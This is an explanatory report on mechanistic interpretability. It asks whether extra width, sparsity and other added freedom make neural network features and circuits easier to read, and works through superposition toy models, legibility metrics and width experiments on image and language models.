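# Do Added Degrees of Freedom Make Neural Networks Easier or Harder to Understand?

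## What counts as an added degree of freedom, and what counts as legible?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Training adjusts these weights so that the function's outputs fit a body of examples. Current language models have billions of weights, and nobody picks them by hand, so the people who build a model usually cannot say how it arrives at a given output. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out from the weights and the intermediate values the network computes.

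How easily we can understand a trained network depends partly on its design. Designers can give a network more neurons than its task needs, more routes for a signal, or more flexible components. The mechanism that training finds is then sometimes cleaner and confined to fewer places, and sometimes more tangled or duplicated. In this report, a degree of freedom is anything that training can set independently, such as a weight, the choice of which weights are nonzero, a gate or a routing decision. Legibility is how easily a person or an automated tool can find, state and test what a part of a trained network does.

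### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, which starts as a learned vector for that token. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it.

A layer has two blocks. The attention block contains several attention heads, and each head computes how strongly the current position should draw on each earlier one, then copies information across accordingly. The other block, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write its contribution as

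$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $h$ is the residual stream. The matrix $W_1$ turns $h$ into a longer list of numbers, $\sigma$ applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry separately (setting negative entries to zero, for instance), and $W_2$ maps the result back to the size of the stream. Each entry of the longer list is a neuron. One row of $W_1$ determines which patterns excite it, and one column of $W_2$ determines what it writes back. Even a small language model has a great many: *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) puts the count for Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, at 239,616.

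Because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, we have some reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful. That reason does not apply to the residual stream, because nothing in the architecture distinguishes its individual coordinates from other directions.

### Features, circuits and units with several meanings

A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is Python code", that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations (its units' values on a given input). A circuit is the set of units and connections that carries out one behaviour. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) traced a circuit that closes a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head later copies the type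 to the place where the string ends.

Few neurons are as easy to interpret as those two. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, described in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022). In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap and the features interfere. This makes some polysemantic neurons unavoidable, but polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition, as a case with two features and two units shows.

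Let features $a$ and $b$ each be 0 or 1, and suppose the two units hold

$$u_1 = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}.$$

Both units respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But there are only as many features as dimensions, and the two feature directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere. The scaled sum $(u_1+u_2)/\sqrt2$ recovers $a$ exactly, and the scaled difference $(u_2-u_1)/\sqrt2$ recovers $b$. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws this example as a 45-degree rotation of a clean code.

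Training can produce something similar for good reasons. Chan (2024), in the forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, describes a network with four neurons that learned to multiply two numbers. It approximately used the identity $xy = \frac14[(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2]$, so its neurons track sums and differences. Someone who varied $x$ and $y$ one at a time would find neurons that respond to either, and might call them tangled, although $x+y$ and $x-y$ are good features for multiplication.

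The distinction affects what extra dimensions can do. If neurons are polysemantic because features outnumber dimensions, adding dimensions might separate the features. If the features merely lie at an angle to the neurons, there were already enough dimensions, and the remedy is either a better choice of axes or some pressure in training to align the features with the neurons. Chan expects superposition to explain a substantial part of the polysemanticity in real models, and had no demonstrated case of a real model where misalignment was the cause instead.

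### Five kinds of added freedom

"Bigger" and "more flexible" cover at least five different changes:

- More units: extra neurons, attention heads or residual-stream coordinates.
- More nonzero weights: extra connections that carry a value.
- More choice about which weights are nonzero: the same number of live connections, with more places where training may put them.
- Input-dependent selection: gates, which scale a signal by a factor computed from the current input, and routers, which pick a few of many small networks ("experts") for each token.
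- Richer functions per component: parts that can each compute something more complicated.

More choice about where the weights go is the least familiar of these. Gao and colleagues note that specifying which weights are nonzero takes on the order of $L_0 \log N$ bits, where $L_0$ is the number of nonzero weights and $N$ is the number of available positions. Specifying 1,000 positions takes about 4,700 bits if there are 10,000 available and about 11,400 if there are a million. The network has 1,000 nonzero weights either way, but in the second case training can arrange them in far more ways.

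The clearest example of a network with richer components is the Kolmogorov–Arnold network. An ordinary connection multiplies its input by one number, while each connection in a Kolmogorov–Arnold network applies a learned curve, which a person can plot and look at. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) includes this design in its survey.

Real designs change several of these at once. Adding a neuron to an ordinary dense layer also adds a full set of incoming and outgoing weights, nearly all of them nonzero. A mixture-of-experts layer adds units, weights and a router, but may hardly change the computation per token. The word "sparse" also obscures which of these is changing. People call mixture-of-experts models sparse because few experts run on each token, but Gao's team at OpenAI counts them as weight-dense because almost none of their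 weights are zero.

### How researchers measure legibility

The easiest measure to apply is an automated description score. Researchers collect passages on which a unit fires, and a language model writes a short description of what they have in common. A language model then uses the description to predict the unit's behaviour on other text. In simulation scoring, it predicts how strongly the unit fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the real values. In detection scoring, which is simpler, the model picks out the passages that contain an activating token. In fuzzing, it predicts whether markers around particular tokens are in the right places. Chan notes that in a simulation-type test, GPT-4 found short descriptions that captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2.

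A high fuzzing score shows that a unit's firing pattern can be described in words, but it does not show whether training created the pattern or whether the network uses it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary. They did this for Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and for copies of the same models with random weights. In the larger models, the trained and random copies had similar fuzzing scores, though in the smallest the trained model had a clearer lead. A random network has learned nothing, so the descriptions must have captured regularities in the text itself. The scores also did not reflect a difference in the dictionary entries. Those from random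 networks tended to fire on one or a few tokens, while those from the trained model became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

Sparse probing starts from a concept instead of a unit and tests how few neurons are enough to predict it. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear classifiers that use at most $k$ neurons to predict whether a concept is present, for over 100 concepts in seven models. If $k=1$ works well, the concept has something close to its own neuron. In the two-unit example above, recovering $a$ perfectly takes $k=2$, not $k=1$. The probe therefore correctly shows that the feature is spread over two units, but it does not distinguish a harmless rotation from superposition.

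The kind of error is also informative. A neuron that fires on every French passage but also on much else has high recall and low precision. It may be polysemantic, or it may represent something broader than French. A neuron that fires only on French nouns has high precision and low recall. These results depend on the examples used. If the dataset contrasts politicians' names with random words, a probe for "politician" may well find a neuron for "person". Researchers also have to specify the concept beforehand, and a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that later layers use it.

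Circuit size comes closer to measuring mechanism. Gao and colleagues took 20 simple Python tasks and, for each, searched for the smallest part of the model that still reached a fixed level of performance. The nodes of these circuits are individual neurons, attention channels, and reads from or writes to single coordinates of the residual stream, and the edges are the nonzero weights between nodes. To find each circuit, they trained an on/off switch for every node and froze the discarded nodes at their average activation. They reported circuit size as the geometric mean of the number of edges across tasks. Weight-sparse models, in which training fixes most connections at exactly zero, needed circuits about 16 times smaller than dense models with similar overall loss.

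Some of that gap probably comes from the definition. The search removes nodes, not individual edges, so in a dense model nearly every possible connection between the surviving nodes counts. The search method also matters. The same team found far smaller circuits with learned switches than with a standard method that ranks nodes by estimated importance. Results on a subject-verb agreement benchmark also varied with the method. In an earlier study that Shi and colleagues review, explaining half of a small model's behaviour took roughly 1,500 neurons, while about 100 dictionary entries explained most of it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, then used a different attribution method and found that about 100 ordinary neurons were enough to control the behaviour. The studies may not be comparable in every respect, but a large circuit is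 at least sometimes the result of a poor search.

Ablation tests what depends on a part of a model by removing or freezing that part, which the other measures do not do. Barez and colleagues define two scores for a set of components. Necessity is the fraction of performance lost when researchers ablate the set, and sufficiency is the fraction that remains when they ablate everything else. Suppose a model gets 90% of cases right. If accuracy drops to 45% without the set, its necessity is 0.5. If accuracy is 81% with only the set, its sufficiency is 0.9. Necessity could be lower than sufficiency because backup components take over part of the set's work when it is ablated, so a low necessity score does not show that the set is unused.

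The result also depends on what replaces the missing activations. Freezing a node at its average keeps it near its usual range. A stricter test replaces it with values from unrelated inputs, and Gao and colleagues report that this test was much harder for their circuits to pass. An even stricter test is whether a circuit predicts how the full model will behave. Their circuit for nested lists averages a bracket signal over all the preceding text, so a long enough list should dilute the signal and make the model close the list wrongly. The full model did fail this way. Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels of strength and reserve the top level for accounts that predict behaviour they were not fitted to. A good probe supports only the second level, that the feature can be read from the activations.

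### When the measures disagree

How legible weight-sparse models seem depends on the measure. They do very well on circuit size. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) applied a harder test to one of them, checking whether each nonzero weight has a short description that holds across all kinds of text. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a small program to recognise such places. Then they restored the weight only at the positions the program flagged. A weight passed if this recovered at least three quarters of the lost performance, restoring it everywhere else recovered at most a quarter, and the program flagged no more than half of all positions.

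Only 15% of the sampled nonzero weights had a short description that held up in repeated tests on fresh text, rising to about a quarter among weights with a large effect. Most of the nonzero weights therefore lack a reliable short description, even though the model's circuits are small. The pass rate is still high compared with dense models. In a separate pair of models with the same architecture, it was 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one.

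Both measures here rank sparse above dense, but Gao and colleagues found a pair that moves in opposite directions. They replaced every node in a circuit with a two-valued switch and measured how much performance suffered, reasoning that a node that is either on or off is easier to explain than one whose exact strength matters. With the total number of positions held constant, fewer nonzero weights gave smaller circuits, but more nonzero weights generally meant that the switches hurt performance less. The switch results were noisy, but tuning the number of nonzero weights for one of these goals would tend to hurt the other.

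A claim that extra freedom made a network easier or harder to understand is incomplete unless it specifies which kind of freedom increased, what stayed fixed, and which measure of legibility changed. "Wider models are more legible" specifies none of these. A testable version would be that, when the number of layers and the number of nonzero weights are held constant, adding units gives the network more choice about where its connections go and shrinks the smallest circuit for a set of simple tasks.

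## Why does a shortage of room entangle features?

Nobody has a list of the features a language model ought to contain, so it is hard to check whether extra dimensions separate them. *Toy Models of Superposition* avoids this problem by using very small networks and made-up features.

### The toy model

The input is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, and each number counts as one feature. A feature is active with probability $p$, in which case its value is uniform between 0 and 1. Otherwise it is zero. The network multiplies the list by a matrix $W$ to get a shorter list of $m$ hidden values, then tries to rebuild the original with the same matrix:

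$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

ReLU sets negative entries to zero, and $b$ is a list of learned offsets, or biases. Column $W_i$ is the direction that stands for feature $i$ in the hidden layer. Training minimises the squared error

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2,$$

where the importance $I_i$ determines how much an error on feature $i$ counts.

The entry of $W^\top W$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the overlap $W_i \cdot W_j$, which determines how much feature $j$ leaks into the output for feature $i$. Without the ReLU, representing more than $m$ features has no benefit, and training keeps the $m$ most important ones. The ReLU changes this because it turns a negative leak into a zero, which is the correct output whenever feature $i$ is absent. Negative overlaps therefore cause no error as long as only one feature is active at a time. A negative bias can also remove small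 positive leaks, but it shrinks the true values too.

So how often features are active matters a great deal. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes networks trained with five features of varying importance and two hidden dimensions. When the features were dense, the two most important each got a dimension and the other three were not represented. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, four features shared the two dimensions as pairs of opposites, and the least important was still not represented. At 90%, all five were represented, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

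### Two features in one dimension

We can work out the simplest case by hand. Take two independent, equally important features and a single hidden dimension.

One option is to keep the first feature and give up on the second. The weights are 1 and 0, and the bias makes the second output equal to that feature's mean, $p/2$, every time. The expected error is then the variance of the second feature, which is its mean square minus its squared mean:

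$$\text{cost of dropping one} = \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}.$$

The other option is to store the features as opposites, with weights 1 and −1 and no bias. The hidden value is $x_1 - x_2$, and the outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. If at most one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. If both are active, let $s$ be the smaller value. The output for the larger feature is too low by $s$, and the other output is 0 when it should be $s$, so the squared error is $2s^2$. The mean of $s^2$ for two independent uniform values is $1/6$, and both features are active with probability $p^2$, so

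$$\text{cost of sharing} = p^2 \cdot 2 \cdot \frac16 = \frac{p^2}{3}.$$

Sharing gives a lower loss than dropping a feature when $p < 4/7$. At $p = 0.1$, the loss is about 0.031 from dropping a feature and about 0.003 from sharing. Dropping a feature causes error whenever that feature is active, while sharing causes error only when both features are active at once, which is much rarer if features are sparse.

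With a second hidden dimension, each feature can have its own dimension and the loss falls to zero. Sharing a dimension then no longer reduces the loss, but neither does aligning the features with individual hidden units.

Similar calculations show what happens when the features are not equally important. With $p = 0.3$ and the first feature's importance fixed at 1, the best of these arrangements ignores the second feature if its importance is below about 0.24. Between 0.24 and about 4.2, the two features share the dimension. Above that, the second feature takes the whole dimension and the first drops out. The best weights jump from one arrangement to the next instead of changing gradually, because the loss curves of two quite different arrangements cross. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls this a phase change. The team trained ten networks at each combination of importance and sparsity,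 and found a similar sharp boundary between ignoring a feature, having it share a dimension and giving it a dimension of its own.

The calculation compares only a few hand-picked arrangements and omits at least one, in which the hidden unit stores the sum of the two features, with both weights at $1/\sqrt2$. For equally important features and no bias, the loss is $p/3 - p^2/4$, the same as from dropping one feature and guessing its mean. Shi and colleagues mention an exact calculation by Tom McGrath, for a version of the model without biases, in which weights like these appear when features are dense and both are important. A shortage of dimensions can therefore mix features even when they are too frequent to store as opposites, but the two values can then no longer be recovered separately.

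### Dividing up the dimensions

With more features and dimensions we need a measure of how much room each feature gets. *Toy Models of Superposition* defines the dimensionality of feature $i$ as

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length one. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature, and the denominator adds up everything that lies along its direction, including the feature itself. A feature at right angles to all others has $D_i = 1$. In a pair of opposites, each has $1/(1+1) = 1/2$. Three directions at 120 degrees in a plane have $2/3$ each, and the five in a pentagon have $2/5$. A feature that the network ignores has 0.

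Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call the same quantity capacity, and prove that the capacities in a layer add up to at most its number of dimensions. They then treat training as dividing this fixed budget among features. At the optimum, a small increase in capacity must reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that has some capacity but less than a full dimension, because otherwise shifting capacity between those features would lower the loss. A feature gets a full dimension if even its last increment of capacity reduces the loss by more than this amount, and no capacity if its first increment would reduce the loss by less.

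Whether any features share depends on the returns. If each extra bit of capacity is worth less than the one before, spreading the budget makes sense. If each is worth more, the best division is all or nothing. To get exact formulas, Scherlis and colleagues used a network that computes a weighted sum of squares, $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, with fewer neurons than inputs. The result depends on the kurtosis $\kappa$ of the features (the mean fourth power divided by the squared variance, for a feature with mean zero), which is high for values that are mostly zero and occasionally large. For $\kappa \le 3$ no features share. For $\kappa > 3$, feature $i$ shares if

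$$\frac{2}{\kappa - 1}\,\lambda < v_i < \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is a threshold that falls as the layer gets more dimensions. A feature that is active with probability $p$ and then uniform on $[-1,1]$ has $\kappa = 9/(5p)$, so sharing requires $p < 0.6$. This is close to the 4/7 of the two-feature case, although the model and the task are different. At $p = 0.1$ the kurtosis is 18, and the features that share are those with importance between $\lambda/8.5$ and $\lambda$.

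An extra dimension lowers $\lambda$, and the most important of the features that shared dimensions get their own. But the lower edge of the band also falls, so features that the network used to ignore start to share dimensions. Sharing stops only when no features remain below the band, and natural language probably has a very long tail of rare ones.

### What extra width buys first

The prediction that more room reduces sharing is thus reliable only when the set of represented features is fixed. In a network with 30 hidden dimensions and 400 equal features, the Anthropic team found that doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features learned, so each feature had as little room as before.

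Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, worked out when this stops. They trained the same model at different widths on 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, with an average of 50 active per input. In narrow networks the features split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and the other with directions of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished them. As the width grew, more features joined the first group, until at a critical width the network represented all of them.

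As width increased, the number of features per dimension rose up to about that point and then fell. A researcher who looked only at the initial rise could conclude that width makes networks harder to read, while one who looked only at much wider networks could conclude the opposite.

Their explanation resembles the two-feature calculation. Leaving a feature out adds the same loss at any width. Representing it adds loss through interference with the other active features, and this loss falls as the width grows because random directions overlap less in a larger space. The critical width is roughly $\bar E \log(n/\bar E)$, where $n$ is the number of features and $\bar E$ is the average number active at once. For their main experiment this is about 265, up to a constant factor. Above the critical width, the network represents every feature, and the loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to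 the width. The features still interfere over a very wide range of widths, because each can have its own dimension only once the width reaches 10,000.

The assumptions of equal frequency and independence are both unrealistic. When Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent than others, the network represented the frequent ones first and had to be wider to represent them all. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, networks kept correlated features at right angles when they had enough room, placed them close together when they had less, and stored only a combination of them when they had less still. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained networks to compress lists of the words that occur in internet text, and found that overlap between words that tend to occur together can help reconstruction. Some overlap therefore carries information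 about which features go together, and shouldn't be read as damage from a shortage of room.

Dataset size also affects what a network stores. In a very preliminary follow-up, researchers at Anthropic trained the toy networks on limited data and found that the networks stored individual training examples in superposition, rather than general features. Extra room in such a network might just hold more memorised examples.

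### Adding neurons to a toy network

The model so far has no neurons in the usual sense, because it applies no nonlinearity to the hidden values. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) studied a network with a layer of neurons whose number they could vary independently. They used a fixed random matrix to compress 512 features, eight of them active on an average input, into 64 numbers. The network passed these numbers through a layer of ReLU neurons and had to recover all 512 features. They called a neuron monosemantic if its strongest response to any one feature made up more than 99.9% of its summed responses to all features.

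Adding neurons mostly had the effect that the shortage account predicts. Up to about 512 neurons, one per feature, wider layers had lower loss and more monosemantic neurons. Beyond that, the loss barely improved, and the extra neurons mostly increased the number of monosemantic ones. The *fraction* of monosemantic neurons was highest at about one neuron per feature, though the team suspected that longer training would have raised it in the widest layers.

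However, extra width did not guarantee monosemantic neurons. With 1,024 neurons, twice as many as features, networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the lowest rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, and another five had two. Because these solutions had the same loss, which one a network reached depended on the training process.

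The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which makes sense because such a neuron stays off unless its input is fairly strong, so faint interference from other features doesn't activate it. Jermyn and colleagues used this to steer training. They started all the biases near −1, so that no neuron fired, and let them drift slowly towards zero until neurons began to respond. These networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried, with about the same loss as ordinary networks. They did slightly better than ordinary networks with more than 512 neurons, and slightly worse with 256 to 512. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively suggest that mixing features compensates for having too few neurons. On a harder task, computing absolute values, the negative start worked only with a slower drift or a higher learning rate.

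Even the cleanest networks kept a small group of neurons that responded to most features. This group had 65 neurons when the input had 64 dimensions, 33 when it had 32, and about 130 when it had 128. The team found that together these neurons compute a rough linear copy of the input, which the network uses to adjust how confident its outputs are. This computation involves all the features at once, so there is no reason to expect that adding neurons would split it up.

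The input to the neurons can also have too few dimensions for its features. When Jermyn and colleagues made features more frequent, monosemantic neurons became rarer, and almost none remained once a typical input had twice as many active features as dimensions. Extra neurons can't restore information that was lost when the features were compressed into the input. In a transformer, the residual stream might similarly limit the neurons that read from it, however many there are.

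### Mixing with room to spare

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) argue in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that features can end up on the same neuron by accident, even when there are plenty of neurons for all of them. Their preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, demonstrates this in a variant of the toy model that has no biases and at least as many hidden neurons as features. They trained it on one feature at a time and added a penalty on the total size of the activations.

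The penalty concentrates each feature on a single neuron. The network starts with small random weights from each feature to every neuron. Learning to represent the feature increases each weight in proportion to its current size, while the penalty reduces every weight by the same amount. Weights above a certain threshold therefore grow, and those below it shrink. This threshold rises with the feature's total strength until only one weight is left, usually the one that was largest at the start.

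With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, two given features have their largest starting weight on the same neuron with probability $1/m$. Half the time these weights have the same sign. The features then interfere, and at least one of them has to give up the neuron. Otherwise they have opposite signs, and the ReLU removes the interference completely. This is the same arrangement as the pair of opposites above, and because the two features never occur together in the training data, it costs nothing. There are about $n^2/2$ pairs, so the expected number of mixed neurons is about

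$$\frac{n^2}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2m} = \frac{n^2}{4m}.$$

The team tested this with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the formula held fairly well. It predicts 64 accidentally mixed neurons in a network of 256 and four in a network of 4,096. Adding neurons helps, but very slowly. Although 256 neurons are enough for each feature to have its own, the expected number of mixed neurons only falls below one at about 16,000 neurons.

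The main objection is that real features sometimes occur together. A commenter on the report predicted that mixing would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if the training data included such combinations. The researchers agreed that the result depends on features not occurring together, but thought this fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely coincide. Occasional coincidences also may not undo mixing once it has formed. To separate two opposite features, training has to give one of them a small weight on a second neuron. The penalty on that weight grows in proportion to its size, but the reduction in interference grows only with its square, so the first small step increases the total loss. Coincidences could still prevent the features from pairing up earlier in training. The penalty is a weaker part of the demonstration because language models aren't usually trained with one,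 though Lecomte and colleagues report that noise in the neurons can also cause accidental mixing.

These accidents depend on the starting weights, so changing the training might fix them without changing the architecture. The preliminary report suggests duplicating a mixed neuron and reducing the outgoing weights so that the two copies together have the same effect as the original. Adding a little noise and training further might then lead each copy to take over one feature, though the team had not tried this.

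The loss gives a rough way to tell the two causes apart, because adding dimensions lowers the loss when features share for lack of room. In the experiments of Jermyn and colleagues, the loss had almost stopped falling by 512 neurons, so the mixing that remained in wider layers needed another explanation. Language models still improve as they get wider, and Shi and colleagues report that the models' losses fit the inverse relation between loss and width found in the toy model, though nobody has established that interference is the cause. Shortage is therefore a plausible source of much of the mixing in language models, but we can't estimate its share from the toy results, and *Incidental polysemanticity* lists this as an open question.

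## Does a wider layer have more readable neurons?

Results from toy models suggest that widening a layer should make its neurons easier to read if training aligns features with neurons and the network doesn't use the extra width to represent more features. Researchers were testing width on image networks well before anyone developed this theory, and their results seem to conflict, partly because they measured different things.

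### Concept detectors in image networks

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) ran an early test on convolutional image networks, in which each unit responds to one pattern wherever it occurs in a picture. They collected images labelled with nearly 1,200 concepts, such as dogs or chequered patterns, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they took the positions where its activation was in its top 0.5% and compared them with the area labelled for each concept. The score is the area where the two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. A unit counts as a detector for its highest-scoring concept if that score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, but the team found that other thresholds ranked the networks in the same order.

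They then widened AlexNet, a network with five convolutional layers, by tripling its last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units. After training on photographs of places, the wide version was half a percentage point less accurate than the standard one, but it had many more detector units, and these covered many more distinct concepts. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended account of the work, the researchers tripled every convolutional layer except the first. This network was half a point more accurate than the standard one, and they found more distinct concepts throughout its convolutional layers.

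Some of the gain could come from a change other than width. The researchers also removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, which normally process the output of the last convolutional layer, and classified each image from the units' average activations instead.

Widening the last layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of distinct concepts. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that recognising places may not require more. A third possibility is that the wider layers had detectors that the method can't count because the things they detect were missing from the list of labels.

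A further experiment supports reading these networks one unit at a time. The team applied a random rotation to the 256 units of the standard layer, which mixes them without losing information. The rotated units matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units, so training had aligned many concepts with single units.

### Counting detectors and scoring the average unit

Suppose that 100 of a layer's 256 units each detect a different concept, and that 200 of the 768 units in a wider layer do. The wider layer detects twice as many concepts, but a smaller share of its units detect one (26% instead of 39%), so a unit picked at random from it is less likely to make sense.

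The ranking of real networks can also depend on whether we count distinct concepts or concepts per unit. Among the architectures in the extended study, ResNet had the most distinct concepts in its last convolutional layer, while VGG had the most relative to its number of units. In the widest versions of AlexNet, if the number of concepts stays about the same between 768 and 2,048 units, the ratio of concepts to units falls by more than half. The number of concepts can also differ from the number of readable units, since ten units that all detect dogs are ten readable units but only one concept.

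The researchers preferred the count because it reflects how many different concepts a layer covers. That is reasonable for someone who wants to find a unit for a particular concept. The count is less useful for someone who wants to account for everything a layer does, because something could go unnoticed in any unexplained unit. In the made-up example, the number of unexplained units rises from 156 to 568.

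### Readable directions without readable neurons

In *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019) looked at whole layers as well as single neurons. They trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits, with either 20 or 2,048 neurons in the layer before the output. Both networks got 99.0% of the test digits right.

An activation atlas visualises a layer by placing its activations for many images on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together, and averaging the activations within each cell of a grid. For each cell, an optimiser generates an image that pushes the layer's activations in the direction of that average. The wide network's atlas had detail that the narrow one's lacked. For instance, it separated 4s with a closed top from other 4s, and 7s with a crossbar from other 7s.

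Single neurons showed the opposite pattern. Images generated for neurons in the narrow network looked somewhat like digits, but those for the wide network did not. Gilboa and Gur-Ari found the same on small colour photographs, comparing 64 with 2,048 neurons at nearly equal accuracy. They judged the images by eye and showed only a random selection of neurons, so they could have missed a small group of readable neurons, though they doubt one exists.

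The wide layers had readable directions that did not line up with neurons. The problem here was probably alignment rather than lack of room, since 2,048 neurons should be plenty for ten digits and their common variants. The atlases also suggest that some of the extra width went to additional features. When the researchers trained a new classifier on the frozen features for a task the network had not seen, wider networks did much better, even though width had barely affected accuracy on the original task.

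A wide network's features also differ from the combined features of several narrow networks. Duzgun, Jelassi and Li (2024), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Features?*, tried to reconstruct one wide network's features from linear combinations of the features of many separately trained narrow networks. When the narrow networks were well under half as wide, this worked worse than using the features of a second wide network. They also could not fully reconstruct the narrow networks' features from those of the wide network. Widening a layer can therefore change which features it represents, as well as how many neurons represent them.

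### What people can predict about a unit

A more direct test is whether people can predict when a unit will respond. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested 767 randomly chosen units from nine image models and collected over 130,000 human responses. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that hardly activated it. They then had to say which of two new images activated it more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

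All nine models scored around 80% with natural images as examples, and none was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest. The researchers had thought that larger models might do better because they could give more units a feature of their own. The closest comparison for our question is between ResNet-50 and its wider version, WideResNet-50, and it showed no difference of practical importance.

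Even the 80% depended on an easy test, because the two new images came from the extremes of the unit's activations. When the researchers used images with slightly less extreme activations, around the 99th percentile, performance dropped sharply in both of the models they retested. People understood fairly well what made a unit respond most strongly, but they understood its other responses much less well.

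Another flaw in the test is that its baseline differs between models. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, probably because the weakly activating examples still helped them rule out an answer. ResNet-50 was slightly ahead in the original study, with 83% against 80%, but ViT-B/32 comes out ahead if we subtract each model's baseline. Nobody has published such a baseline for WideResNet-50, so width could have a small effect, good or bad, that the test doesn't show.

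Larger samples do suggest that width matters. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced human participants with an automated measure of image similarity, which agreed well with the human results, and applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 models. A layer's width and its position in the network influenced how readable its units were. More accurate models also tended to have less readable units, so comparisons between models of different accuracy can mislead.

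Colin and colleagues used a different task. People saw examples of a feature and clicked where they expected it to appear in a new image, with scores scaled so that 50 is chance. The features came from sparse autoencoders, so the scores measure directions, not neurons. Of two models trained on labelled images, the one with layers 384 units wide scored 80.3 and the one with layers 768 units wide scored 86. Four other models, also 768 units wide but trained in other ways, scored between 71 and 79.7. Features were somewhat easier to locate in the larger of the two models trained on labelled images, but training method made at least as much difference as doubling the width.

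### Varying width and activity separately

None of these studies varied width while controlling how many neurons were active at once. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, did this with 35 small language models. Each has five layers and a residual stream of 256 numbers, and the researchers trained all of them on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by a language model. Each MLP has $256M$ neurons, where $M$ is the width multiplier. After the ReLU, a rule called TopK keeps only the $K$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero:

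$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)).$$

The team trained a model for every combination of seven widths, from $M=1$ to $M=64$, and five limits on the number of active neurons (8, 16, 32, 64 or no limit). They then used GPT-4o-mini to run a description test, a form of detection scoring, on 100 random neurons from each of four of these models. The score is the share of new examples that GPT-4o-mini classified correctly, so chance is 0.5.

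| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, $M=1$ | 256 | none | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, $M=4$ | 1,024 | none | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, $M=32$ | 8,192 | none | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, $M=32$ | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Width alone probably helps a little. The score rises by 0.10 from the narrowest dense model to the widest, and their intervals only just touch. The change in score from $M=1$ to $M=4$ is well within the noise. Limiting the widest model to eight active neurons raises the score by another 0.20, about twice the gain from making the layer 32 times wider.

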